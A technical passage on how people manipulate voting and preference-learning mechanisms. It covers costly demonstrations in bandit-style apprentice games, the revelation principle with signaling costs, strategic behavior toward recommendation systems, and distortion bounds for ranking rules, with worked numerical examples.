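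Bartholdi and colleagues found an exception, a scoring method used by chess federations that they called second-order Copeland. Each pair of options meets in a majority vote, and the option with the most victories wins. Ties go to the option whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Moving one option up a ballot can therefore help the options that have beaten it, so the manipulator can't fill her ballot one place at a time. They proved that her problem is NP-complete. Any fast method that always solved it would also solve a huge class of other problems that have no known fast method. According to Conitzer and Walsh, later researchers proved similar results for several other rules, including instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

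This protection is weaker than it sounds. When there are few options, the manipulator can try every ranking, since a computer can quickly check the 6 rankings of three options or the roughly 3.6 million of ten. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, which a manipulator may never meet. Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm for manipulating instant runoff whose running time grows with the number of options M roughly as 1.62 to the power M. For 20 options, that factor is about 15,000, compared with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. In Walsh's experiments, this algorithm was often fast even with hundreds of options.

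Could some other rule be hard to manipulate in nearly every case? Several researchers have addressed this by asking how often a random set of ballots gives someone a profitable lie. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, found a lower limit for rules that have at least four options and treat them all alike. Mossel and Rácz extended the result to all rules with at least three options. Let ε be the share of ballot combinations on which a designer would have to change a rule's result to make it strategyproof. The probability that someone can profit from lying is then at least

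ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · N⁶⁷ · M¹⁶⁶).

With ten people, ten options and ε = 0.1, this lower limit is 10⁻²⁸⁷, which guarantees almost nothing, though Mossel and Rácz didn't try to find the best constants. But the limit shrinks only polynomially as N and M grow, so opportunities to manipulate can't become exponentially rare unless the rule is very close to a strategyproof one. Mossel and Rácz also proved that a manipulator needs little skill, because randomly reordering four neighbouring options on a random person's ballot succeeds with a probability that has a similar lower limit. These results assume that every ranking is equally likely. Real preferences have more structure, which, according to Conitzer and Walsh, often makes manipulation easier to compute.

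Having many voters also protects against manipulation by small coalitions. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a wide class of rules and under some assumptions about how people vote, the threshold is about √N people, where N is the number of voters. As N grows, the chance that a coalition can change the result approaches zero if it is much smaller than √N and one if it is much larger. With 10,000 voters, the threshold is on the order of 100 people.

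Ignorance of other people's votes can also protect a rule from manipulation. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks had only partial information, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate. They learned to manipulate the Borda count well but had little success against instant runoff, even though a manipulator who knew every ballot could often have gained by manipulating it. The difficulty probably came from what the networks didn't know about the other votes, since even six candidates allow only 720 rankings, too few for the number of possible ballots to be the obstacle. More capable networks might have made better use of the same information.

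## When do demonstrations that cost something keep people honest?

Hard computation and missing information only stop people from finding a profitable lie, but a loss from telling the lie can make it unprofitable. When Ana prefers x but votes for y under plurality, she loses nothing by casting the false vote. If she had to live with y for a week before the machine decided, she would lose a little every day, and the lie might no longer be worth it.

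### The bandit apprentice game

In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues turned this idea into a game in which several people take turns operating a robot that must later act for all of them. In each round, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets one person choose which arm to pull. As in the bandit described earlier, people know what the arms are worth to them, but the robot observes only their choices.

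In the simplest version, each person pulls T times and then the machine pulls once. Each person's pulls earn reward directly and also serve as their report.

Call a pull truthful if it goes to one of the person's favourite arms. Let u* be the value of the favourite and Δ the gap between it and the next best arm. For Ana, u* = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. Now take any number γ between 0 and 1, and suppose that

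T > u* / ((1 − γ)Δ).

Fickinger and colleagues' theorem is that anyone whose share of truthful pulls is below γ would have done strictly better by pulling their favourite every time. The proof compares what such a person loses with the most they could gain:

1. A truthful share below γ means that more than (1 − γ)T pulls went to inferior arms.
2. Each of those pulls loses at least Δ, so together they lose more than (1 − γ)TΔ.
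3. The machine's pull is worth at least 0 to an honest person and at most u* to a dishonest one, so misleading the machine can't gain more than u*.
4. If T satisfies the inequality, (1 − γ)TΔ is larger than u*, so the loss exceeds the gain.

The argument does not depend on how the machine turns pulls into a decision. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to a rule they call plurality voting with shared control, in which the machine treats each person's most frequent arm as their vote and pulls the arm with the most votes. To register a false vote, a person must spend at least half of their pulls on inferior arms, so γ is 1/2 and the threshold becomes 2u*/Δ. For Ana this is 2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 10, so more than 10 pulls are enough to keep her honest. If everyone's favourite is worth less than C and everyone's gap is larger than ε, T > 2C/ε is enough to keep the whole group honest.

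This rule has no dictator and lets any option win. Gibbard's theorem does not apply to it because people care about their own pulls as well as the machine's.

However, no single T works for everyone. Someone with utilities (0.501, 0.499, 0) needs more than 501 pulls under this bound, because each false pull lowers their utility by only 0.002. Fickinger and colleagues therefore claim honesty for all possible preferences only as T approaches infinity.

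The guarantee also requires that people not react to one another's pulls, a condition their model leaves out. Suppose T = 11 and Chi always pulls z. Ben watches Ana's first pull, then pulls x throughout if she pulled y, and z throughout if she didn't. If Ana is honest, she gets 5.5 from her own pulls and 0.1 when the machine picks z, for a total of 5.6. If she pulls y once and x ten times, she gets 5.4 from her own pulls, but x wins and she gets another 0.5, for a total of 5.9. Ben's behaviour is odd, but a dominant strategy has to be best whatever others do. A designer can restore the guarantee by hiding people's pulls from each other until everyone has finished.

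### Ana's vote when it has a price

The bound of 10 pulls is conservative because it allows for a machine whose choice swings between worthless and perfect for Ana. Under plurality, her false vote for y gains her only about 0.067, which is less than the 0.1 she loses from a single false pull, so one pull is enough to keep her honest.

In terms of the demonstration weight, one pull by Ana and one by the machine correspond to β = 1. If Ben shows y and Chi shows z, Ana's totals are:

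| | Her own demonstration | The machine's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana shows x (honest) | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| Ana shows y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The same comparison shows how many people a price of this size would keep honest. Write a person's utilities in descending order as u₁, u₂ and u₃. A lie can help them only when the other two people split between their second and third choices. Honesty then leads to a three-way tie and gives βu₁ + 1/3. Switching to the second choice gives βu₂ + u₂. The lie therefore pays when

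(1 + β)u₂ > βu₁ + 1/3.

When β = 0, this is the earlier condition for an ordinary vote, u₂ > 1/3. When β = 1, it becomes 2u₂ > u₁ + 1/3, which Ana's utilities don't satisfy, since 0.8 is less than 0.833.

To turn these conditions into shares, we can represent each possible combination of ordered utilities as a point in a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For any β, the line between honest and dishonest people runs from the corner of complete indifference, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), to the opposite side, so the dishonest share of the triangle's area equals the dishonest share of that side. Along that side, u₃ is 0 and u₁ runs from 1/2 to 1. When β = 0, people gain from lying if u₁ is below 2/3, so the dishonest share is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3. When β = 1, they gain only if u₁ is below 5/9, so the share is (5/9 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/9.

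Fickinger and colleagues give the same two figures, 1/3 and 1/9, in their December 2020 paper. Their July paper gives 1/9 as the share of people who could gain by lying in an ordinary vote but not in a vote by demonstration. That share should be 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, so the July figure looks like a mistake.

For any β, the same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β). However, someone who could gain from a lie in some situation may not be in that situation. If three people's utilities are drawn uniformly at random, their favourites all differ in 2/9 of cases. Only in those cases can someone gain by lying to a machine when the others are honest.

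| β | People who could ever gain by lying | Groups of three in which someone gains when the others are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 16% |
| 1 | 1/9 | 7% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 2% |
| 10 | 1/63 | 1% |

The share of people with a reason to lie never reaches zero. Those who remain care very little whether they get their first or second choice but strongly dislike the third, so they lose little by lying and have a lot to gain from keeping the third option out.

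### Collegial mechanisms

The December paper extends the idea from single choices to trajectories. A mechanism is collegial if people obtain a large enough share of their reward through their own demonstrations. Person i, with reward function Rᵢ, now chooses a trajectory τᵢ to maximise

β·Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(machine's trajectory)].

Fickinger and colleagues state two thresholds for β. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, every mechanism is straightforward when β > M. If rewards can be any real numbers, the condition is β > M/γ, where γ now stands for the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lesser one.

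The bandit reasoning also applies to a single choice. A dishonest demonstration loses a person at least βγ and gains them at most M. In the running example, the largest utility is Chi's 0.65 and the smallest gap is 0.1, so β > 6.5 is enough to keep all three people honest. For Ana alone, the threshold is 5. It was 10 in the bandit game because she could submit a false vote while still using half of her pulls on x.

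"Every mechanism" includes terrible ones, such as one that picks z if Ana shows x and picks x if she shows anything else. Showing x gives her 0.5β + 0.1 and showing y gives her 0.4β + 0.5, so she honestly shows x, her favourite, once β exceeds 4. The mechanism then picks z, the option she likes least. When β is this high, honesty comes from the value of the demonstration itself and is no evidence that the mechanism uses the answers well.

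The word "collegial" also points to a limitation, because it is easier to keep people honest with the machine when it matters less to them. At β = 5, an honest Ana gets 2.5 from her own work and at most 0.5 from the machine. The general guarantee therefore applies to her only when at least five sixths of her reward comes from her own work.

Fickinger and colleagues also varied β in a gridworld with two demonstrators, one of whom was always honest. The other became honest when β rose above about 100, and the group's welfare from the machine's path increased significantly. This threshold depends on the scale of the features, because the solver weighed β times the demonstrator's reward against a squared distance from the target feature counts. Missing the target by ten visits to a square, for example, counts as 100. The threshold therefore doesn't mean that people must care about their own demonstration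 a hundred times as much as about the machine's action. The run also covers only one pair of preferences.

### Longer tasks and equally good demonstrations

The December thresholds compare β with M, the bound on the reward for one step. But rewards add up over T steps in both the demonstration and the machine's trajectory, so the thresholds are too low for longer tasks.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth 0 or 1 to Ana, so that M = 1. There are three routes, worth 10, 9 and 0 to her. Ben shows the route worth 9, Chi shows the route worth 0, and the machine chooses a route by plurality vote, breaking ties at random. Let β = 2, which is above M. If Ana shows her favourite route, she gets 20 from the demonstration and an expected 6.33 from the three-way tie, or 26.33 in total. If she shows Ben's route instead, she gets 18 from the demonstration and 9 from the vote, or 27 in total, so she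 does better by lying even though the stated condition holds.

β is large enough to keep people honest if it exceeds the highest possible value of the machine's trajectory divided by the smallest possible loss from a dishonest demonstration. With whole-number rewards and no randomness, this means β > T·M, or β > 10 in the example.

Chance can make the threshold higher still. A wrong turn that matters only one time in a hundred may lose just 0.01 on average, even if all rewards are whole numbers. A similar problem arises with real-valued rewards because γ measures gaps from the best reward anywhere in the environment. If Ana's best reward is 1 but she reaches a fork that offers 0.5 or 0.49, the dishonest turn loses her only 0.01, while γ is 0.5.

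Ties cause a different problem, because a person's best demonstration can then depend on what the others show. Suppose Ana values x and y at 0.45 each and z at 0.1, and β = 5. If Ben shows x and Chi shows z, her best demonstration is x, because it makes x win. If Ben shows y instead, her best demonstration is y. No demonstration is best in every case, so the mechanism isn't straightforward for her at any β. But she never has a reason to show z, so whichever option she shows is one of her favourites. The July result has to be read in this weaker sense too, since it explicitly allows tied favourites. Ties would be common on a grid, where a person can often make the same moves in a different order and collect the same reward.

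### Why small lies matter

Economists have long studied partial verification, a harsher way to make lying costly. The mechanism can detect some lies but not others, so a person can submit only certain false reports. This is equivalent to giving every lie a cost of either zero or infinity. Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a soft version of partial verification, because the cost of a false demonstration rises with how bad it is for the demonstrator.

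In *Mechanism Design* (2012), Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues proved that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds even if the only lie available to a voter is to swap two neighbouring options on the ballot. Ana's lie is such a swap, because it only moves y above x. Blocking every larger lie would therefore leave a designer with the same few honest ranking rules as before.

Costly demonstrations penalize small lies, but only in proportion to how much the person cares about the difference. This is why the smallest gap is in the denominator of the thresholds.

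A designer who can use payments doesn't need to be certain of detecting a lie. Caragiannis and colleagues also studied mechanisms that catch each lie with some probability and then withhold the liar's payment or impose a fine. If every lie has a positive chance of detection, a designer can implement any rule truthfully, although the payments may have to be large. One of their examples is a committee member who votes against a preference expressed in a private email and risks embarrassment if the email leaks. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025) shows that if one test is the most discerning for each type of person, a designer can give everyone who claims to be that type the same test.

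A designer can also check only the people whose reports matter most. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) begins with a facility on a street that should go midway between the two residents who live furthest apart. Those two have a reason to exaggerate, and nobody else can affect the result. If the designer verifies their addresses and ignores anyone who lied, honesty becomes everyone's best choice.

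For general votes, the method picks each option with a probability that rises steeply with its total reported value, then checks a small set of people. With M options, checking about (ln M)/ε people brings welfare to within a fraction ε of the best possible and leaves little to gain from lying. For ten options and ε = 0.1, that is about 23 people, whether a hundred or a million take part. But the method requires a way to verify reports, and although a certificate can prove where someone lives, it is hard to think of one that would prove Ana values y at 0.4.

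### When the best rule expects people to pretend

So far the aim has been to make people demonstrate honestly. But when reports have costs, the revelation principle can fail, so the best mechanism may be one in which people demonstrate dishonestly.

Kephart (2017) gives a small example in the thesis *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, which Kephart and Conitzer (2021) developed into a journal article of the same title. Beth wants to buy a crate of produce from Pam if it is fresh or decent, and to reject it if it is rotten. Selling the crate is worth 20 to Pam. Using dyes and scents, she can make decent produce look fresh or rotten produce look decent at a cost of 10, or make rotten produce look fresh at a cost of 30.

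If Beth accepts anything that doesn't look rotten, Pam spends 10 to disguise a rotten crate as decent and gains 10 overall. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam won't pay 30 to sell a rotten crate for 20, but she will pay 10 to disguise a decent one as fresh. Beth then makes the right decision every time, but only because Pam disguises the decent crates. Without payments, no rule that keeps Pam honest does as well, because Beth would have to accept crates that look decent, and Pam would then disguise rotten ones to match.

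Kephart works out exactly when a designer can safely consider only mechanisms in which people report truthfully. If every lie is possible and there are no payments, every lie a given type of person could tell must lower that person's utility by the same amount. Demonstrations don't meet this condition, because showing y lowers Ana's utility by 0.1β, while showing z lowers it by 0.4β.

Payments relax the condition, but demonstrations can still fail it. When every lie is possible, the loss from pretending directly must never exceed the total loss from going through an intermediate person. The running example fails this test. Ana loses 0.4β by showing Chi's favourite, z, but the route through Ben totals only 0.2β, because Ana loses 0.1β by showing Ben's favourite, y, and Ben loses 0.1β by showing z. Kephart's theorem implies that, with losses like these, the best mechanism involves pretence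 for some decisions, but it doesn't imply that the decision these three people face is one of them.

Finding the best mechanism is much harder when the revelation principle fails. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* proves that the problem is then NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and everyone has the same utility function.

*Score-based mechanisms* applies Myerson's more general form of the principle to costly reports. In this form, people first state their type for free. Pam could truthfully tell Beth that the crate is decent, and Beth could reply that she will buy it only if Pam makes it look fresh. Kephart accepts this but finds it of little help, because the designer still has to work out which demonstration to ask of each type.

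### How much do real demonstrations cost?

In practice, β depends on how much people do for themselves before the machine takes over and how long the machine's decision lasts. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on the demonstration rises with the number of demonstrations and falls with the number of times the machine acts. If the machine's choice lasts 1,000 rounds instead of one, Ana's bound rises from 10 pulls to 10,000.

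Longer demonstrations can also reduce social welfare, which in the July game is measured by the value of each pull to the whole group. With 11 honest pulls each, Ben's pulls of y yield 2.75 less for the group than pulls of x would, and Chi's pulls of z yield 0.55 less. The group loses 3.3 in total to secure honest reports for one decision, in which the best and worst options differ by only 0.25. That loss is worthwhile only if the machine goes on to act many times, which again increases the temptation to mislead it.

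β is likely to be large when a machine learns from work that people would be doing anyway. A taxi driver who wanted to mislead a system that learns from routes would have to drive bad routes and lose fares. The price is also in the right currency, because it depends on how much the driver values a good route. When voters can pay money to show how strongly they feel, Fickinger and colleagues point out, unequal wealth makes the payments hard to interpret. Rating an answer or pressing a "like" button is close to the other extreme, with almost no direct consequence for the person who does it.

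Recommendation systems are an in-between case, because people listen to a song for enjoyment but their listening also affects what the system recommends next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people respond to that influence. They recruited 750 people to use a custom music player and analysed data from 657 of them. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups couldn't come from the music.

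People who expected recommendations pressed "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times on average in a five-minute session. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent roughly 18 per cent less time on each song on average. In a separate comparison, people who heard that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons about 80 per cent more than people who heard that it mainly tracked listening time.

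Cen and colleagues interpret the quick skipping as people giving up immediate enjoyment to train the algorithm. The experiment can't show how much enjoyment they gave up, because skipping a bad song sacrifices none. The participants also weren't competing with each other, since each expected their own recommendations. Their behaviour looks more like the teaching in a single-user assistance game than like Ana's false vote. Still, in a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid seeing too much of them.

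Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, found in a survey about TikTok that nearly 60 per cent of respondents said they actively shape their feeds. One described carefully watching videos from the "correct" category to the end, even uninteresting ones. That person thought the influence on later recommendations was worth the time.

In Haupt and colleagues' model, this can happen even when the platform and its users have the same goals. People first choose what to watch, and the platform then uses those choices to guess which group they belong to. Someone with minority tastes may avoid popular videos they would enjoy so that the platform doesn't mistake them for a mainstream user. Better recommendations can be worth losing a few minutes of enjoyment if they last for months.

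This calculation changes with how much a person values the future. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied a seller who learns what to charge from one buyer's decisions. A buyer who refuses a worthwhile price loses a bargain now but may get lower prices later. If each round matters to the buyer only 90 per cent as much as the one before, all rounds together are worth at most ten times the first, so a seller who experiments for long enough can make the buyer lose more by pretending than lower prices would later return. If the buyer values all rounds equally, later savings can always make up for the loss. Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's losses then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever pricing algorithm the seller uses. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the same limit for any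 buyer who is patient enough.

A platform can't make its users impatient, but it can reduce the influence of particular choices. Haupt and colleagues suggest telling users that universally popular content won't affect their recommendations, or adding an automatic incognito mode for things people want to watch without consequences. Either would let people watch what they like, but the platform would learn nothing from those choices.

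## Do honest choices reveal enough to serve the whole group?

A costly demonstration can make people show their true favourite, but it reveals nothing about how they value the other options. Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the problem in their December 2020 paper with two people and three options. To make their numbers concrete, suppose a machine orders one shared dinner every night for Dan and Eve:

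| | Curry | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the machine asks for a demonstration, Dan honestly orders curry and Eve honestly orders sushi. Pizza is best for the pair, but neither has a reason to order it.

### Regret that keeps growing

Regret is the total welfare lost over time compared with always taking the best option. If the machine settles on curry or sushi, the pair loses 0.2 every night, so regret after T nights is 0.2T. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proved two results about a machine that watches people for a while and then commits to one option. With one perfectly rational person, regret is zero whatever that person's preferences, because the first demonstration shows the best option. With several perfectly rational people, regret grows in proportion to T for some combinations of preferences.

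Watching for longer wouldn't help, because a couple who valued their favourites at 1 and everything else at 0 would place the same orders as Dan and Eve. Pizza would lose that couple 1.0 a night. The lowest average loss the machine can guarantee with either couple is 1/6 a night, which it achieves by ordering pizza one night in six.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) describes the single-person version, the assistive bandit, in which a person requests an arm in each round and a machine pulls either that arm or another. The machine sees the requests but not the rewards. If the person requests the best arm more often than any other, the machine can pull the most-requested arm, and its total expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. For example, if Chi independently requests z 60 per cent of the time, x 30 per cent and y 10 per cent, the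 paper's bound limits this total to about 9.7. Someone playing an ordinary bandit, who has to discover the rewards by trial and error, can't avoid regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Chan and colleagues focused mainly on people who are still learning what they like. Copying the most common request can fail for these people, because a person may settle too early on a mediocre arm and the machine will keep pulling it. The machine can prevent this by sometimes pulling every arm itself, less often over time. Surprisingly, a person who chooses badly alone can be easier to help. Someone who repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss never settles on the best one, but each request shows the machine whether the last pull succeeded, whereas Dan's orders give no such information about pizza.

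### Getting a ranking out of rewards

To learn more than favourites, Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that leads each person through all the options. It has up to M rounds, where M is the number of options:

1. In each round, every person chooses an option.
2. If a person hasn't chosen that option before, the machine carries it out and the person gets the reward. The option also gains 1/t points, where t is the number of the round. A repeated choice earns no reward and no points.
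3. After each round, the machine stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and picks an option at random, with equal chances.
4. If it completes all M rounds, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points.

The stopping probability gives the machine exactly a 1/2 chance of completing all the rounds. The July paper's text omits the "1 −" from this probability, which looks like a mistake. Without it, the machine would complete all the rounds less than 1 per cent of the time when there are three options.

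Fickinger and colleagues base their case for honesty on impatience. Someone who prefers to get rewards sooner will take their favourite first, their second choice next and so on, so the order of their choices matches their ranking. In the running example, Ana, Ben and Chi would choose as follows:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Chi | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
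| 1 | x | y | z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | y | x | x | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | z | z | y | 2 | 1.83 | 1.67 |

The final lottery picks x 36 per cent of the time, y 33 per cent and z 30 per cent. Counting the cases where the machine stops early, the group's expected total is about 1.001, compared with 1.0 for picking at random and 1.1 for always picking x. Ben likes x and z equally, and if he took z first, all three options would get the same number of points.

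For Dan and Eve, the mechanism does slightly worse than picking a dish at random, with an expected total of 0.661 rather than 0.667. Curry and sushi each get 1 + 1/3 points, while pizza gets 1/2 + 1/2, so the mechanism orders pizza only 30 per cent of the time. The rankings show that pizza is everyone's second choice, but not that they like it almost as much as their first.

The group also loses value during the rounds themselves. If all three rounds take place in the running example, the nine pulls are worth 9.0 to the group, whereas nine pulls of x would be worth 9.9. Fickinger and colleagues' welfare guarantee covers only the machine's final action, so it does not account for this loss.

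### Is impatience necessary?

Suppose people hand in rankings and the machine picks each option with probability proportional to its points. This is the same as drawing one person at random and then an option from that person's ranking, with first place twice as likely as second and three times as likely as third. Ana's ranking matters only when the machine draws her, and then an honest ranking is worth 0.40 to her, while putting y above x is worth 0.37, whatever Ben and Chi do. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) calls rules of this kind point-voting schemes, all of which are strategyproof. They also fit Gibbard's theorem, since each scheme is a lottery over rules that are each controlled by one person.

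People therefore have a reason to order their choices honestly even if they aren't impatient. Those who know the rule want their favourite to have the most points, and those who don't know it want the best reward first. Even a perfectly patient person who ignores the final lottery should start with their favourite, because the machine may stop before the later rounds. As in the bandit game, though, people mustn't see each other's choices before everyone has finished.

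Knowing the rule does let Dan try another trick, which is to order curry again in the third round instead of sushi. He loses nothing, since sushi is worth 0 to him and a repeated choice earns no reward, but sushi gets 1/3 of a point less. If the machine reaches the final lottery, the lottery's value to Dan rises from 0.327 to 0.36.

Ana could likewise refuse to choose z. If her own turns and the machine's choice count equally, she would lose an expected 0.063 by wasting a turn and gain only about 0.008 from the lottery. If the machine's choice lasted ten rounds, the trick would benefit her too. Dividing a person's unused points equally among the options they never chose could fix this, since Dan's missing 1/3 of a point would then go to sushi even though he never chose it.

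### Distortion and the harmonic rule

Fickinger and colleagues measure the mechanism's performance by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio, over all possible utilities, of the best achievable social welfare to the welfare the mechanism delivers. A mechanism with a distortion of 4 therefore always delivers at least a quarter of the best possible welfare. For Dan and Eve, the ratio is 0.8/0.661, or about 1.21. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure the welfare lost when a rule has only limited information, such as rankings.

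Their bound for the mechanism is O(√(M log M)), which means that distortion grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M). It comes from Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, who analysed the same lottery for ordinary rankings. Their harmonic rule picks an option at random half the time and in proportion to points the other half. The proof assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1:

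1. An option in place k on someone's ranking is worth at most 1/k to them, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and the total is 1. An option's points are therefore at least as large as its total utility.
2. All the points together add up to at most N(ln M + 1), where N is the number of people.
3. A random pick is worth N/M to the group on average. Since the rule picks at random half the time, it always delivers at least N/(2M).
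4. Suppose the best option has at least N√((ln M + 1)/M) points. The rule then picks it with probability at least 1/(2√(M(ln M + 1))) and so delivers at least that share of its welfare.
5. If the best option has fewer points, its welfare must also be below N√((ln M + 1)/M), by step 1. The N/(2M) from step 3 is then a large enough share.

In both cases the ratio is at most 2√(M(ln M + 1)), where M is the number of options. With 100 options this bound is about 47, while picking at random has a distortion of 100. But the bound only improves on random choice when there are at least 15 options. With three options the bound is 5.0, while a random pick guarantees a ratio of at most 3.

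Ebadian and colleagues point out that no ranking rule can improve on random choice by more than a constant factor unless each person's utilities add up to 1 or are limited in some similar way. Without such a limit, one person might care enormously about the outcome and the others hardly at all. Recent work such as *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) still assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1.

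A common alternative is to assume that everyone's favourite is worth 1. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) shows that every strategyproof ranking rule then has a distortion of at least the order of M^(2/3). *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2019) proves a limit of the same order and gives a strategyproof rule that reaches it. Half the time, this rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws one person at random and picks at random from about the top M^(1/3) options in their ranking.

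### How much of the loss comes from honesty?

Any rule that uses only rankings can do badly, even if everyone is honest. Boutilier and colleagues prove this with an example that can be illustrated with 100 options and 100 people. Divide the people into ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. Whatever lottery the rule uses, at least one of the ten favourites has at most a 10 per cent chance of being picked. Suppose the ten supporters of that option value it at 1 each and everything else at 0, while the other 90 people value every option at 0.01. That option is then worth 10.9 to the group and every other option is worth 0.9, so the rule achieves at most 1.9 on average. The best option is worth 5.7 times as much. In general, this kind of example forces a distortion of at least the order of √M, where M is the number of options.

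Ebadian and colleagues' stable lottery rule achieves this order. Half the time it picks at random from all the options. Otherwise it draws a shortlist of about √M options and picks one of those at random. The lottery that draws the shortlist ensures that, for any option, fewer than N/√M people on average prefer it to everything on the shortlist. Large groups are therefore likely to have something they like on the list. The rule's distortion is at most 2√M, or 20 for 100 options.

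This rule can't be strategyproof. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, proved that every strategyproof ranking rule has distortion at least on the order of √(M log M), which the harmonic rule achieves. In the worst case, then, requiring strategyproofness raises distortion by a factor of only about √(log M), and most of the loss comes from relying on rankings.

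| Rule | Strategyproof? | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Order of M² |
| Draw one person and pick their favourite | Yes | Order of M^1.5 |
| Pick any option at random | Yes | M |
| Harmonic rule | Yes | Order of √(M log M) |
| Stable lottery rule | No | Order of √M |

Ebadian and colleagues report that M² is the best possible order for rules that don't use chance. The figure for drawing one person comes from *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023). Drawing one person does much better if people and options are points in a space and people prefer closer options. The total distance is then at most three times the minimum. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* also gives a modified harmonic rule that does nearly as well by this measure and keeps distortion within logarithmic factors of √M when each person's utilities add up to 1.

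Worst cases may also be rare. Boutilier and colleagues show that if every utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the Borda count gives the highest expected welfare of any rule that uses only rankings. In the running example, Borda picks x if Ben ranks x above z. In the paper's tests on simulated and real preferences, Borda and similar scoring rules lost very little welfare on average. But the Borda count is easy to manipulate, so these results apply only if people rank honestly.

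### Finding out how strongly people feel

The machine lacks cardinal information, meaning how much people value each option as well as how they rank them. People's mistakes can supply some of it. The July theorem about growing regret assumes that people always choose their favourite. If Dan instead chose with probabilities proportional to exp(utility), as in the Bradley–Terry model, he would order pizza about 35 per cent of the time, while someone who valued only curry would order pizza 21 per cent of the time. After enough dinners the machine could tell them apart, as long as it knew how error-prone they were and neither was pretending. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) extends the distortion measure to voters whose rankings are partly random.

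The machine can also give each person a random threshold between 0 and 1 and ask which options they value above it, as Bhaskar and colleagues propose. Dan, who values pizza at 0.4, approves it with probability 0.4, so the number of people who approve an option is an unbiased estimate of its total utility. With enough people, picking the option with the most approvals brings distortion close to 1, but for three options, their bound guarantees welfare within about 5 per cent of the best only with around a million people. A version that asks each person about a single option also gets close to 1 in large groups. Both versions can be manipulated, since Dan can help curry by rejecting pizza whatever the threshold.

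When the machine already has rankings, asking people for a few numerical values can limit distortion. Ebadian and colleagues cite a result by Amanatidis and others that asking each person to value on the order of (log M)² options keeps distortion below a constant, however many options there are. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) notes that research has partly shifted to such questions, and compares them to job interviews, which are informative but costly. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) questions whether people can state even a few values accurately. It looks for mechanisms that benefit from correct numbers but do not do much worse than mechanisms that use only rankings when the numbers are wrong.

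Strategic people may give wrong numbers. Checking reports is one remedy, but Fotakis and colleagues prove that a strategyproof mechanism must verify at least the order of log M people to keep distortion below a constant. Approximate honesty is easier to achieve. In *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018) give an approximately strategyproof mechanism that uses stated utilities and has a distortion close to 1. They also study a rule like the adding machine that Chi manipulated. Its equilibria can be arbitrarily bad for the group, but the ones people reach by naturally adjusting to each other's reports are close to the best possible.

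Exact honesty is also possible if people reveal their values through choices about risk. Boutilier and colleagues mention that decision analysts measure utilities with "standard gamble" questions. Suppose the machine draws one person and offers them either their second choice for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of their favourite and a 40 per cent chance of their least favourite. Dan values the gamble at 0.36 and pizza at 0.4, so he takes pizza, and so would Eve. The pair gets a total of 0.8, and neither has a reason to lie, since whoever is drawn decides alone. But the same offer would give Ana, Ben and Chi an expected total of about 0.92, less than a random pick would. Ana would take the guaranteed y, and her choice would not show that y is the worst option for the group.

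## Can payments make honest reporting optimal?

A choice between a sure thing and a gamble shows how strongly one person feels, but it also lets that person decide for everyone. Payments can measure strength of feeling without letting one person decide. The machine picks an option as the adding machine did, then charges each person for any loss their report causes the others.

### Paying for the difference you make

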